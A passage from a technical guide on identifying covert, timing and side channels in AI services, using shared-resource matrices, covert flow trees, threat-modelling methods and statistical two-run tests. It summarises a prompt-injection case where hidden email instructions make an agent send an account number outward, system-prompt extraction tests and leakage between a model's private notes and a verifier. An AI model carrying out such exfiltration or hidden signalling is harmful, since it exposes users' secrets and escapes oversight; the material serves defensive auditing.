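A partial guarantee still narrows the search, and it stays valid longer than a test result. If the observer sees the same thing whatever the secret is, no future model can extract the secret from it, however capable. The SWE-bench history had no such protection when agents began to search it. A proof about O needs rechecking when the system or the observer's access changes, but not when someone releases a better model.

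When a system uses randomness, guarantees about individual channels may not hold for the channels combined. Suppose that a service picks a random bit r for each reply, shows r in the text, and replies quickly if r matches a secret bit and slowly if it doesn't. The text alone reveals nothing about the secret, and neither does the delay alone, but anyone who sees both learns it. Separate proofs that the text and the delay each leak nothing would be correct, but a proof for an observer who sees both has to analyze them together.

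For example, if a proof covers text and packet sizes jointly and the finished code matches the design, testers could skip testing that combination. They could then spend their time on delays, the order of tool calls and the shared hardware, including how each combines with text and packet sizes.

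## Listing channels from the design

Testers can check delays and shared hardware only if somebody has listed them. Several methods help analysts build such a list from a system's design, before there is a finished system to measure, and one of the oldest needs only a table.

### The shared-resource matrix

By the early 1980s, security analysts knew many covert channels but had mostly found them by unsystematic searching. Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, proposed a more orderly search. His method puts features such as file locks and the passing of time in the same table as ordinary data:

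1. List every attribute that more than one program can sense or change. A file's lock and its size are separate attributes, because one program may see only the lock and another only the size.
2. List the operations that programs can perform.
3. For each operation, write R beside every attribute it refers to and M beside every attribute it can modify. In a written description, words such as "if" and "checks" point to an R, while "set" and "replace" point to an M.
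4. Trace indirect effects. Suppose that logging in reads the password file and updates a list of active users, and a second operation reads that list. The second operation may reveal something about the password file, so it gets an R there too. Repeat this until no new marks appear.
5. Take each attribute that has both an R and an M, and check whether one party can influence what another perceives.

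Kemmerer gives minimum conditions for two kinds of channel:

| | Storage channel | Timing channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Both parties can access the same shared attribute | Both parties can access the same shared attribute |
| Sender | The sender can make the attribute change | The sender can alter how long the receiver takes to detect a change |
| Receiver | The receiver can detect the change | Both parties have a clock or another way to judge time |
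| Coordination | Something starts the exchange and keeps the steps in order | Something starts the exchange and keeps the steps in order |

The matrix helps with the first three rows, but Kemmerer says that finding a workable sequence of steps takes "imagination and insight". His conditions also assume two cooperating programs. A side channel has no deliberate sender, so the analyst must instead check whether the victim's ordinary work changes the attribute in a way that depends on the secret. If it does, the observer only needs to look at the right time.

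The analyst labels each remaining cell with one of four verdicts: a permitted route already exists, the observer learns nothing useful, the observer senses only its own changes, or there is a potential channel. Kemmerer's example was a small system in which programs open, read and lock files. Of its 28 verdicts, only four were potential channels. One of these worked much like Lampson's file-lock signal. It let a program that could read a file send signals to a program that could only write to that file.

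The next step is to estimate how fast a channel could be. In another of Kemmerer's examples, two programs take turns on a processor, and the sender encodes b bits in the length of its turn. If switching between programs takes time T and the clock measures units of u, the rate for the longest message is

b / (T + 2ᵇu).

With T at 1 millisecond and u at 1 microsecond, one bit per turn gives 998 bits per second, and eight bits give 6,369. With 16 bits, the rate falls below 250, because each extra bit doubles the number of different delays the sender needs. Kemmerer calls his figures strict upper limits, since other programs on the machine would add noise.

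Engineers also used the matrix on a real product, a secure device that connected computers to a network. They found channels with a typical speed of 20 bits per second and a worst case of 5,000, and redesigned the device to block or slow them.

### An assistant with two customers

Suppose that a provider runs one AI assistant for a law firm and a construction company, which should learn nothing about each other. In this invented design, people can do five things:

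- **Send a prompt.** The request joins a shared queue. The service checks a shared prompt cache for a matching opening, writes a reply, and adds the tokens to the customer's usage counter.
- **Save a document.** All customers' documents share one list of names, so a customer who chooses a name already in use gets an error message.
- **Read a response.** The customer sees the reply or error message and can time its arrival.
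- **View usage.** Each customer sees the total on its own counter.
- **Read the log.** The provider's support staff can see who made each request, when, and how large it was, but not its text.

This is the completed matrix, with the indirect effects in brackets:

| Attribute | Send a prompt | Save a document | Read a response | View usage | Read the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored prompt openings | R, M | | (R) | (R) | (R) |
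| Request queue | R, M | | (R) | (R) | (R) |
| Delay before the first word | M | | R | | |
| Reply size | M | | R | | |
| Document names in use | | R, M | (R) | | (R) |
| Error message | | M | R | | |
| Usage counter | R, M | | (R) | R | (R) |
| Log | M | M | | | R |

For example, customers can't look inside the prompt cache, but they can see how long a response takes, which depends on what the service found in the cache. "Read a response" therefore gets an R for stored prompt openings.

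Now take the law firm's activity as the secret and the construction company as the observer:

| What the company observes | What it might reveal | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay of its own reply | Prompt openings the firm has sent | Potential timing channel |
| Delay of its own reply | How busy the firm is | Potential timing channel |
| Error when saving a document | Names of the firm's documents | Potential storage channel |
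| Size of its own reply | Nothing about the firm | Harmless, because only the company's own prompts affect it |
| Delay of its own reply | The firm's usage total | Harmless, because the counter doesn't affect the delay |
| Its own usage total | How busy the firm is | Harmless, because waiting uses no tokens |
| Its own usage total | Prompt openings the firm has sent | Harmless while cached and uncached tokens count equally |
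| The log | The firm's requests | Harmless, because customers can't read the log |

The prompt cache meets the conditions for a timing channel. Both customers use it, the company has a clock, and the firm's prompts can speed up the company's replies. The company still has to guess how one of the firm's prompts begins and send that text while the firm's prompt is in the cache. The earlier audit of commercial services showed that this works best with long prompts.

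This kind of channel is much older than language models. A recollection on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, describes a demonstration from about 1976. One program signalled to another by reading or not reading certain pages of a public library file. The second program could tell which pages had been read because a page that was not already in memory took longer to fetch. The programs communicated at teletype speed, which surprised a colleague who had just explained that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. An analyst who assumed that reading a file changes nothing would have missed this channel.

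*The Rainbow Books* describes two ways to leak information through a shared resource. One user can use it up, so that another user's request fails, or change its status in a way the other user can detect. The queue can leak in both ways, since a full queue might produce an error and a half-full one a longer wait. With only two customers, a delay that isn't due to the company's own requests probably comes from the law firm, but with thousands, the company could infer much less about any one of them.

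The error message is the easiest of these leaks to overlook, because an error suggests that the protection worked. Millen (1987) gives access-denial messages as an example of information that access controls don't cover. If the construction company can't save a document called "Harlow merger", somebody else has probably used that name. Keeping a separate list of names for each customer would close this channel.

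The usage total is harmless only because the provider doesn't discount cached tokens or list them separately. If it did both, the company could send a guess and look for the discount. That would be easier than timing the reply, because network delays don't affect the bill. In that case, the analyst should give cached tokens their own row. *The Rainbow Books* recommend a similar split for an operating-system table in which only some changes could carry a signal.

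The verdicts also depend on who the two customers are. If two people in the same firm may read each other's prompts, they learn nothing from a shared cache that they couldn't already look up. But reply size is harmless only with respect to the construction company. An eavesdropper on the law firm's network could measure the size of the encrypted reply, and the matrix has no column for listening to the network.

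### What an incomplete description does to the matrix

Kemmerer recommends the matrix because it can increase confidence that a team has found every channel, but he doesn't claim that it guarantees this. A team can build the matrix from a written description, a formal specification or finished code, and each may contain attributes that the earlier versions lacked. In his example, the row for the result that an operation returns to its user appeared only when he moved from the written description to a formal specification. Finished code adds changes that no programmer wrote explicitly, such as updates to memory tables when a program needs a page that isn't loaded.

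The government guide in *The Rainbow Books* shows how much a written description can miss. It compares a matrix for three internal variables of an operating system, made from the reference manuals, with an automated analysis of the source code. The matrix missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. More than half of the marks for the operations it did include were incomplete.

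A language-model service may be harder to describe than that operating system. Kemmerer assumes a single processor that runs one program at a time, whereas an AI service runs many requests at once on several machines. The analyst can still use the method but has to add attributes such as which requests share a batch or a network link, and their values may change from second to second.

The UC Davis course *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) calls the method "comprehensive but incomplete" because it doesn't explain how to identify the shared resources or the operations that use them. The lecture treats this as partly an advantage, since analysts can start with a rough design and add detail later. It also reports that analysts found two covert channels when they applied the matrix to a secure computer called the Secure Ada Target.

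### Covert flow trees

The matrix shows which attribute might carry information, but not the sequence of operations that would carry it. To find these sequences, Kemmerer and Porras (1991), in *Covert flow trees*, arranged the same kind of data as a tree. The analyst starts with the result, that an observer has recognised a change in some attribute, and works backwards to the operations that could produce that result.

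According to UC Davis, the top of a tree requires an operation that changes the attribute and a way for the observer to recognise the change. The observer can recognise it directly, through an operation that returns the attribute's value, or indirectly, through an operation that reads the attribute and changes a second one, which the observer must then recognise in turn. Each branch ends in an operation or, if no operation can do what the branch requires, in a failure mark. The analyst limits how many times a path may repeat a loop, because the tree might otherwise never end.

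A tree for the assistant's prompt cache could look like this:

- The construction company learns whether a certain opening is in the cache. This requires both of the following:
  - **A change:** the law firm sends a prompt with that opening.
  - **Recognition,** by any one of these routes:
    - Directly, by listing the cache's contents. No operation does this, so the branch fails.
    - Through the delay, by sending the same opening and timing the response.
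    - Through the usage counter, by sending the same opening and viewing usage. This branch fails unless the page separates cached tokens.

Only one complete path remains: the firm sends a prompt, then the company sends a guess and times the response. A tester can try this sequence, which makes it more useful than a pair of letters in a table. The tree also shows that a change to the usage page would open a second path, so adding noise to the delay would no longer be enough.

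Kemmerer and Porras designed their trees for storage channels, and this example goes beyond that use by treating a delay as a stored value. Gaps in the matrix also carry over to the tree. If nobody has listed the delay as an attribute, the recognition branch appears to fail, so the cache looks safe.

### Questions from a data-flow diagram

Many software teams start from a data-flow diagram, which shows processes, data stores, outside parties, and arrows for the data moving between them. The assistant's diagram would show the two customers and the support staff, the process that writes replies, and stores for the cache, documents, usage and log. The analyst then applies STRIDE's six categories to the parts of the diagram. *STRIDESEA* (Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to an online immunisation system, using Microsoft's software to generate threats from the diagram.

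For the assistant, the categories lead to questions like these:

| STRIDE category | Question about the assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Could the construction company send requests in the law firm's name? |
| Tampering | Could anyone alter a saved document or a reply on its way to the customer? |
| Repudiation | Could a customer deny making a request because the log has no record of it? |
| Information disclosure | Could anyone else read the firm's prompts, documents or replies? |
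| Denial of service | Could one customer fill the queue and leave the other waiting? |
| Elevation of privilege | Could a customer gain the support staff's access to the log? |

These questions are useful, but they make it easy to miss the leaks. Jawad and colleagues describe information disclosure as unauthorised access to stored or transmitted information, with sensitive health data as the example, so a reader would naturally think of the content. The queue appears under denial of service, where a long wait is a nuisance to the customer, and the analyst has to notice separately that the customer can also learn something from the wait. The diagram has no symbols for delay and size because they are properties of the arrows.

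LINDDUN applies a similar procedure to privacy. Jawad and colleagues list its categories as linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. Detectability, also called "detecting", is the most relevant to unintended channels. It covers cases in which someone can tell that a thing exists or has happened without being able to read it. For the assistant, an analyst might ask:

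- Can the construction company tell that someone has saved a document with a particular name?
- Can someone on the firm's network tell that a lawyer was using the assistant at two in the morning?
- Can support staff tell from the log that the firm uploaded something very long just before a merger announcement?

The first question leads to the error-message channel, and the other two concern observers missing from the verdict table. This category therefore prompts better questions about channels than information disclosure does. It is less suited to leaks that reveal what a message says, through its token lengths, for example. Jawad and colleagues also describe a full LINDDUN analysis as complex and time-consuming, which has led to lighter versions such as LINDDUN GO.

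### Guide words for one data flow

Engineers who study hazards in chemical plants use a short list of *guide words* to imagine how a process might depart from normal. For each pipe, they ask what would happen if it carried more than intended, less than intended, or nothing. To find channels, an analyst can apply the same words to the size, timing and presence of each data flow, then ask which secret might cause the difference and who would notice it.

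Here are examples for replies from the assistant to the law firm:

| Guide word | What differs | What it might reveal | Who could notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More | The reply is unusually long | The lawyer asked for a draft, not a quick answer | An eavesdropper |
| Less | The reply is very short | The assistant refused the request | An eavesdropper |
| Early | The first word arrives quickly | Someone sent the same opening before | The lawyer |
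| Late | The reply pauses in the middle | The assistant consulted an outside register | An eavesdropper |
| Absent | No reply arrives | A filter blocked it | An eavesdropper or the support staff |
| Out of order | A later request finishes first | The earlier request was harder to process | Anyone who sees both requests and replies |

This exercise can identify possible leaks that a reviewer who reads only the text might miss, such as the very short reply. The text of a refusal may be harmless, but if refusals have a recognisable length, an eavesdropper could learn that the lawyer asked for something the assistant isn't allowed to discuss. The table gives testers a list of differences to measure, but it doesn't prove that any of these leaks exists.

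Order should have its own guide word because an observer may not need a clock to detect it. The UC Davis lecture describes a channel between two virtual machines that share a disk. The receiver first reads from position 150, and the sender then reads from either 140 or 162. When the receiver next requests positions 139 and 161, the disk serves the nearer one first. The receiver can then infer which position the sender chose from the order of the results, without measuring a delay.

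Six guide words and three properties give 18 combinations for each data flow, so the market-report system described earlier, which had 27 flows, would have 486. Some make no sense, such as an early size, but the rest would still be too many for most teams to check. A team could reasonably start with flows that cross a boundary between customers or leave the provider's network.

STPA-Sec, another method from safety engineering, treats a system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. The analyst looks for commands that could lead to a loss. When the analyst is looking for channels, this draws attention to automatic decisions. Suppose the assistant's software moves the law firm to a faster server whenever its workload rises. The construction company, which had shared the firm's old server, might notice that its replies have sped up. Neither customer sent the other any data,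 so the arrows between them wouldn't show the connection. It also helps to ask which automatic decisions depend on a secret and who can see their effects.

### What the catalogues prompt people to look for

Analysts can also work through a public catalogue of attacks on AI, such as MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP list for language-model applications, or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2. The OWASP headings leave out channels of this kind, but the text under them may still cover some. Before relying on any catalogue, an analyst should search the full current edition for terms such as "side channel", "timing", "latency" and "cache", then record the edition and the entries found. A matching entry may describe a different channel. For example, an entry about stealing a model through its hardware would not cover one customer timing responses to learn about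 another's prompt.

When someone turns these catalogues into a working method, the examples they choose affect what analysts look for. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) combines the OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS with a version of STRIDE for AI systems. Its table interprets information disclosure as *model inversion*, in which an attacker recovers training data by querying a model repeatedly. It lists latency under denial of service, where specially written inputs make the model slow and expensive to run. An analyst who followed the table closely would treat delay as damage to the service and look for disclosure in the model's answers.

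Their case study has the same emphasis. They sent a test chatbot 50 hostile prompts, three times each, and counted an attack as successful if the chatbot left its assigned task, disclosed its standing instructions or produced forbidden content. Two defences reduced the success rate from 80 to 15 percent. The success rate measures only what the chatbot wrote, so a chatbot that scored well could still leak information through its response times.

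### Letting a model write the threat model

Language models can now turn a diagram into a list of threats within minutes. This could help teams that have no time to apply guide words to hundreds of data flows, but teams looking for unintended channels need to know how much the list omits.

Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025), in *Auspex*, tested a tool they had built at JPMorgan Chase, with prompts based on the working methods of the bank's threat modellers. They gave it diagrams of eight real banking systems, and it used GPT-4 Turbo to produce 28 to 35 threats for each. One expert per system then judged the threats. In total, the experts rated 142 of the 246 threats as realistic and 85 (35 percent) as false positives. They gave both labels to 16 threats, which suggests that they did not all understand the questions the same way.

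These figures describe only the threats on the list, not any that were missing. Each expert had already made a threat model of the same system by hand, so Crossman and colleagues could in principle have checked the list against those models. They didn't use the models as a reference, since the experts had no standard way of writing them.

Grofsky (2025) compared threats generated by his tool, AegisShield, with 243 threats that people had identified in 15 published case studies. He ran the tool 30 times on each system in the case studies and collected about 8,100 threats. Another program scored how similar in meaning each generated threat was to the published threats in the same STRIDE category. A run succeeded if at least one generated threat scored 0.7 or more, and a system passed if more than half of its runs succeeded.

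This is a low bar for completeness. The average case study had about 16 threats, so a run could match one, miss 15 and still succeed. If a tool had only an 8 percent chance of matching each threat, independently of the others, the probability of at least one match would be

1 − 0.92¹⁶ ≈ 0.74.

About 74 percent of its runs would succeed. AegisShield may have matched far more threats than this, but we can't tell from the pass mark. Grofsky also reports that the tool linked 85.4 percent of the threats it produced to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but that figure doesn't measure how many threats it missed.

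Counting how many of the 243 published threats had a match would better estimate omissions. But a leak missing from the reference list would not count as an omission, which was also true when the students' threat models were marked. For unintended channels, a fairer test would use designs with known leaks, such as a shared prompt cache or a single list of document names, and count how many of those leaks the tool reports. The designs should describe these features in ordinary terms, because a diagram labelled "timing leak" would reveal the answer.

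### Starting with the observer

All of these methods analyze only what somebody has entered. An attribute that nobody listed has no row in the matrix and no branch in the tree. STRIDE and LINDDUN work from the parts of a diagram, and a language model given the diagram may describe only what it shows. Careful work at later stages can't restore what is missing from the description.

One way to reduce the problem is to write down the observers and the physical effects they can perceive before drawing any components:

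1. List everyone and everything that could observe the system, including other customers, staff, outside tools, people on the network and the owner of the hardware.
2. For each observer, list the effects it could perceive: size, timing, order, number, errors, absence and price. For someone who controls or can reach the machine, add memory use, power use, heat and sound.
3. Only then open the design, and find the operations and secrets that could change each effect.
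4. Add these effects to the matrix as attributes, and trace the indirect links again.

For the two-customer assistant, this order brings up several things that the first matrix left out:

| Observer | Effect it can perceive | Missing from the first matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone on the law firm's network | Size and time of each encrypted packet | Individual packets, since the matrix had only the whole reply |
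| Support staff | Pattern of entries in the log | The time of each request as a separate attribute |
| Operator of an outside register | Queries from the assistant | Calls to outside tools |
| Owner of the hardware | Parts of memory in use | Memory access |

None of the studies of designers described earlier tested whether this proposed procedure finds more channels. It can also miss channels if the list of observers is incomplete. But that list is usually much shorter than the list of components, and people can check it without understanding the code. An office manager who has never heard of a prompt cache might remember that a contractor reads the logs.

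The team should repeat the exercise after every optimisation. Kemmerer advised analysts to update the matrix whenever a system changes, but optimisations deserve particular attention. Many of them save time or money by doing less work for some requests than for others, so the saving must depend on something, such as the request itself, an earlier request or the text of the reply. The team can often find a new channel by asking what the saving depends on and who can see it.

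The time a prompt cache saves depends on earlier prompts, and a customer can see it as a shorter delay. The time speculative decoding saves depends on how predictable the reply is, and an eavesdropper can see several tokens arrive together. A change that speeds up every request by the same amount adds no such dependence, so the team can usually review it quickly.

A company that rents its model may not hear about these changes. It can ask the provider to announce any optimisation that treats requests differently, and to state which customers share the stored data. If the provider won't agree, the company can repeat a fixed set of requests from time to time and look for changes in the delays.

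## Finding channels by measurement

Someone who doesn't know how a provider built its service can still find a new channel by measuring the service as it runs. Measurements can also be used to check an entry in a shared-resource matrix or, with luck, to find a channel that the matrix lacks.

### The two-run test

A tester can spot-check noninterference by running the system twice with only the secret changed, recording everything the observer could perceive in each run, and comparing the two records.

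*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reads an account number and an email, and should only write a summary. The email contains hidden instructions. In two runs with the same email but different account numbers, the agent sends a request containing the account number to an outside address. Anyone who sees the requests can tell the runs apart, so the two runs are enough to demonstrate a leak.

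Most services also behave differently from run to run when the secret stays the same, because servers get busy and models generate different words. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) considers one test case run twice with the same agent, attack and defence but a different *hash seed*, a number that can affect how a program orders its data. If the verdict changes, the seed caused the change. A tester therefore also needs pairs of runs with the same secret, to measure how much the system varies on its own.

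A full test has five steps:

1. Choose an observer, a secret and two values of that secret.
2. Prepare two copies of the system that differ only in the secret. Start both with the same cache contents, model version and random seed.
3. Run the copies many times in random order, and include pairs with the same secret.
4. Record everything the observer could perceive, including errors and expected events that don't happen.
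5. Compare the records, then repeat any difference on fresh runs.

The second step is the hardest for AI agents, because a search engine or calendar may return different results each time. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) avoids this by giving agents saved tool outputs. *CascadeLedger* (2026), which audits software that routes requests between cheaper and more expensive models, replays each request with the same query, budget and seed while changing one hidden field at a time. If the software acts differently, the auditor knows which field it depended on.

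Random order matters because server load changes during the day. If a tester ran one copy in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a difference in load could look like a leak.

### Four places to record

The same test can find different channels depending on where the tester records.

| Position | What to record | A secret to vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the network | Size, direction and time of every packet, and the addresses contacted | Whether the user asks about divorce or gardening |
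| In another customer's account | Delays, errors, usage totals, order of replies, and any processing time the service reports | Whether the first customer has sent a certain prompt |
| At a connected tool | Content, time and order of every request, and requests that never arrive | Whether a confidential email asks for a meeting |
| At the model's own input | All the text the model receives, including tool output, file names and time stamps | A password that the model should not see |

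Gu and colleagues limited each reply in their prompt-cache audit to one token, so the total response time was also the delay before the first token. They also varied how many times the "victim" sent a prompt before the "attacker" tried it. One victim request was enough at most of the services where they detected caching, but detecting it in OpenAI's and Azure's embedding models took 25 requests. The researchers suggest that these services may spread requests over several servers with separate caches. An audit with only one victim request per trial would have missed both shared caches. The largest tests on the chat services cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each, so even a small customer could afford one.

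A model can also reveal a secret by what it leaves out. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a model repeated a long list of strings but omitted the one that overlapped with its secret, so the person who supplied the list could tell which string mattered.

A tester can check a model's input by planting a fake password in the system and searching for it in everything the model receives. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agent "skills" with fake passwords and keys. A skill is an add-on that combines written instructions with program code. They started from 17,022 skills and found 520 that exposed credentials. Of the 1,371 issues they classed as vulnerabilities, 1,007 came from debugging messages. Programmers often print a value to check that their code works, and agent software copies whatever a skill prints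 into the model's input, so a user can ask the model for it.

Searching the model's output for the fake password is much less reliable. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (Lorup, 2026) examined whether a proposer's private notes influenced a verifier when one model played both roles, each with private notes and public statements. Lorup planted odd strings in the proposer's notes, but the verifier never repeated them, even when it could see the notes. Counting shared phrases had the opposite problem, indicating 84 percent leakage even when the notes were hidden, because both roles were solving the same problem and wrote the same equations.

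A two-run test did better. Lorup replaced the private notes with notes from another problem, kept the public statement and the verifier's text fixed, and measured the probability the model assigned to that text. The replacement made the text less likely in 54.4 percent of cases when the verifier had access to the notes, and in 13.6 percent when it didn't. Comparing the two rates is more informative than looking at either alone, because an irrelevant change can also make a text slightly more or less likely.

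In the first version of this test, the replacement notes differed in length from the originals. This moved all the later text to new positions, which can change the model's calculations even if the content of the notes has no effect. Lorup corrected this flaw by using replacements of equal length, but some influence from proposer to verifier remained. The model's internal values for the public statement still carried traces of the private notes. When Lorup blocked that route, the scores with the original and replacement notes were identical in all 13,734 comparisons.

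### How many runs are enough?

Cryptographers face a simpler version of this problem when they check whether a program's running time depends on a secret key. *Dude, is my code constant time?* (Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, 2017) describes a small tool for this called dudect. The tool runs a piece of code many times on two classes of input and uses a statistical test to check whether the running times differ between them. It relies only on the measured times, so the tester doesn't need a model of the processor.

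The usual test is Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard error of that difference:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

m₁ and m₂ are the average times for the two groups, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, which measure how widely individual times vary, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. Testers customarily report a leak if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. According to Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Sound and Optimal Leakage Detection Procedure*, a single comparison with no leak would cross either threshold less than once in 100,000 times. In dudect's documentation, the cut-offs are stricter, with a leak considered very likely above 5 and most likely present above 10.

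Suppose the clinic from the earlier example has tried to even out its assistant's replies. A reply now takes 300 milliseconds on average if there is no file on the patient and 310 if there is, with a standard deviation of 40 in both groups. With 100 runs per group, taking the slower group first,

t = 10 / √(40²/100 + 40²/100) ≈ 1.8,

and with 1,000 runs per group,

t = 10 / √(40²/1,000 + 40²/1,000) ≈ 5.6.

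The assistant leaks equally in both cases, but only the larger test crosses the line. The measured averages will also vary by chance, so even 1,000 runs don't guarantee detection:

| Runs per group | Typical t | Chance that t exceeds 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 4.0 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 7.9 | Over 99.9% |

For a 95 percent chance of detecting a difference d when the standard deviation is s, a tester needs about

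n = 2 × (4.5 + 1.64)² × s² / d²

runs per group, or roughly 1,210 in this example. A difference of 1 millisecond would need 100 times as many. The tester should choose d before collecting data, from what would matter to the people the system protects.

The examples published with dudect show t growing in the same way. For an encryption routine with a deliberate leak, t was 0.36 after about 10,000 measurements and had passed 11 by about 20,000. For a routine without a known leak, t was still below 3 after 70 million. When code keeps passing, dudect prints the appropriately cautious message "For the moment, maybe constant time."

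The t-test compares only averages, so it can miss other differences. For example, replies might always take 300 milliseconds under one secret, but take 200 milliseconds half the time and 400 the other half under another. The averages are equal, but an observer could easily tell the secrets apart. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test from the cache audit would detect this difference. Both tests assume independent measurements, but a burst of network congestion can violate that assumption by slowing dozens of neighbouring runs together.

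### Let a classifier look for the pattern

A t-test examines one number at a time, but a leak may be spread over hundreds of packets or appear only when an observer combines the text with the delay. A tester can look for such leaks by training a classifier to predict the secret from all the observables together. If the classifier predicts better than chance on examples left out of its training data, the observables contain information about the secret. The Whisper Leak experiment used this method to detect conversation topics.

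The same test works for proxies in supposedly cleaned data. Suppose a company deletes applicants' sex from 5,000 résumés, trains a classifier on 4,000 to predict it, and tests the classifier on the other 1,000. If 60 percent of the applicants are men, always answering "man" would be right 60 percent of the time, so the classifier has to beat 60 percent, not 50. Suppose it gets 68 percent. The standard error for guessing at that rate is

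√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points,

so a lead of 8 points is far more than chance would explain. With only 50 test résumés, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the same lead would be unconvincing. As in the X-ray experiments, success would prove that the attribute is recoverable, not that a hiring model uses it.

A high score can be misleading if information about the test examples leaks into the training data. Suppose some people applied twice, with one résumé in each set. The classifier could then recognise their addresses and recall their sex without learning anything general. To prevent this, the tester should put all of one person's records in the same set. The tester should likewise split network recordings so that no prompt, day or server appears in both sets. McDonald and Bar Or did this for prompts by keeping some wordings of their question out of training.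 The tester also shouldn't keep adjusting the classifier until it does well on the test set, because the score would then no longer measure how well it handles new examples.

The tester can check the result by randomly reassigning the labels "man" and "woman" among the applicants, giving all of each person's records the same new label, and repeating the whole procedure. The new labels are unrelated to gender, so a classifier that still beats guessing by a wide margin has probably recognised people who appear in both the training and test sets.

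A low score is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be too weak or have too little data. One example is the classifier that could barely tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's. A tester can add an artificial leak, such as a 10-millisecond delay for one secret, and check that the classifier finds it. If it doesn't, a low score is little evidence against a real leak of similar size.

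### False alarms, and leaks that don't matter

A tester who compares 5,000 combinations of signal and secret at the 5 percent level should expect about 250 false alarms even if nothing leaks. The cut-off of 4.5 is strict enough for a few comparisons but not for very many. These figures from Ding and colleagues give the chance of at least one false alarm when there is no leak:

| Comparisons | Cut-off of 4.5 | Cut-off of 5 | Cut-off that keeps the chance at 1% |
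| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.07% | 0.006% | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.06% | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 0.6% | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 5.6% | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 44% | 5.7 |

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. Any such correction makes small leaks easier to miss unless the tester collects more data. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, found that an international standard for testing cryptographic devices allows a 5 percent risk of a false alarm at each of a great many points, so following it exactly would almost certainly fail every device. They recommend a first round of measurements to look for likely leaks, followed by a smaller set of planned tests on new data.

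A real leak can still be harmless. The t value measures the strength of evidence for a difference, and it grows with the number of runs even if the leak stays the same. Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, warns against using the test as a pass/fail criterion for safety without a clear definition of "safe".

At the clinic, a stranger who times one reply and guesses that the patient has a file if the reply takes more than 305 milliseconds will be right about 55 percent of the time. Averaging 105 independent timings for the same patient would raise that to about 90 percent. A limit of one question per patient would therefore protect patients fairly well, even though a tester would still detect the timing difference.

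The stranger needs only 105 timings to make a good guess about one patient, while the clinic's own test needs about 1,210 runs per group. Whitnall and Oswald point out that an attack aimed at one weakness can need much less data than a broad search for leaks. So even if a company's test took thousands of requests, an attack might take far fewer.

### What automated tools caught and missed

Recent tools automate parts of this work, but most tools for AI services examine text. The auditor in *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) is a language model that is given the secret and checks each conversation as it develops. It reports a leak if the conversation contains the secret or if an adversary guesses it correctly with enough confidence. It raised no false alarms on the study's benchmarks, but it can't detect a leak through timing because it examines only the dialogue.

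Automated judges can also misread text. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, agents had to finish tasks without revealing a sensitive conclusion. The judge agreed with a manual review 90.3 percent of the time on whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had leaked the conclusion. That level of agreement is good enough to compare two agents with very different leakage rates, but if only 1 percent of answers leaked, the judge's mistakes could easily outnumber the leaks.

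In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) measured how much an audit misses when it tries only some prompts. They trained models to remember fictitious secrets but refuse to reveal them, then ran all 4,096 prompts from a fixed set on each of 48 combinations of model and secret. At least one prompt extracted the secret in 30 of the combinations. A random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leaking prompt in about 41 percent of those 30 combinations.

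The misses came mostly from secrets that few prompts could extract. If only one of the 4,096 prompts works, a sample of 256 has a 6 percent chance of including it, and an audit would need 3,892 prompts for a 95 percent chance. In a separate comparison, a more persistent search that learned from earlier answers still missed leaks. It failed to recover 15 secrets in 256 attempts, and ten of those leaked to at least one prompt in the full set.

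Chen and colleagues' survey of agent skills would have missed a credential with an unusual name, because the researchers first searched for keywords associated with credentials and excluded the 8,343 skills with no match. Of the leaks they did find, 76.3 percent became apparent only when they considered a skill's written description together with its code.

*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAgent, the most ambitious tool in this group. It searches iPhones for timing and resource channels through which an ordinary app could learn what the user is doing in other apps. A language model reads the system's documentation and proposes signals to measure. SCAgent then checks whether each signal exists, whether an app without special permissions can read it, and whether it varies with the user's activity.

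SCAgent found 39 previously unreported measurements. A classifier using all of SCAgent's signals identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1 percent accuracy. It still reached 95.0 percent without the channels known from earlier iPhone studies, so blocking only those channels would have done little to stop it. The tool doesn't cover power use or direct hardware measurements, and a language model that works from documentation may overlook undocumented behaviour. A similar tool could probably search an AI service's programming interface, but the iPhone results don't show how well it would work.

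### From a finding to a release test

After fixing a channel, a team can keep the experiment and run it before each release. This is an invented test for the prompt cache that the law firm shared with the construction company:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Secret | Whether the law firm has sent a certain prompt of 5,000 tokens |
| Observer | The construction company, using an ordinary account |
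| Observable | Delay before the first word of a reply |
| Sample | 1,210 runs with the firm's earlier prompt and 1,210 without, in random order |
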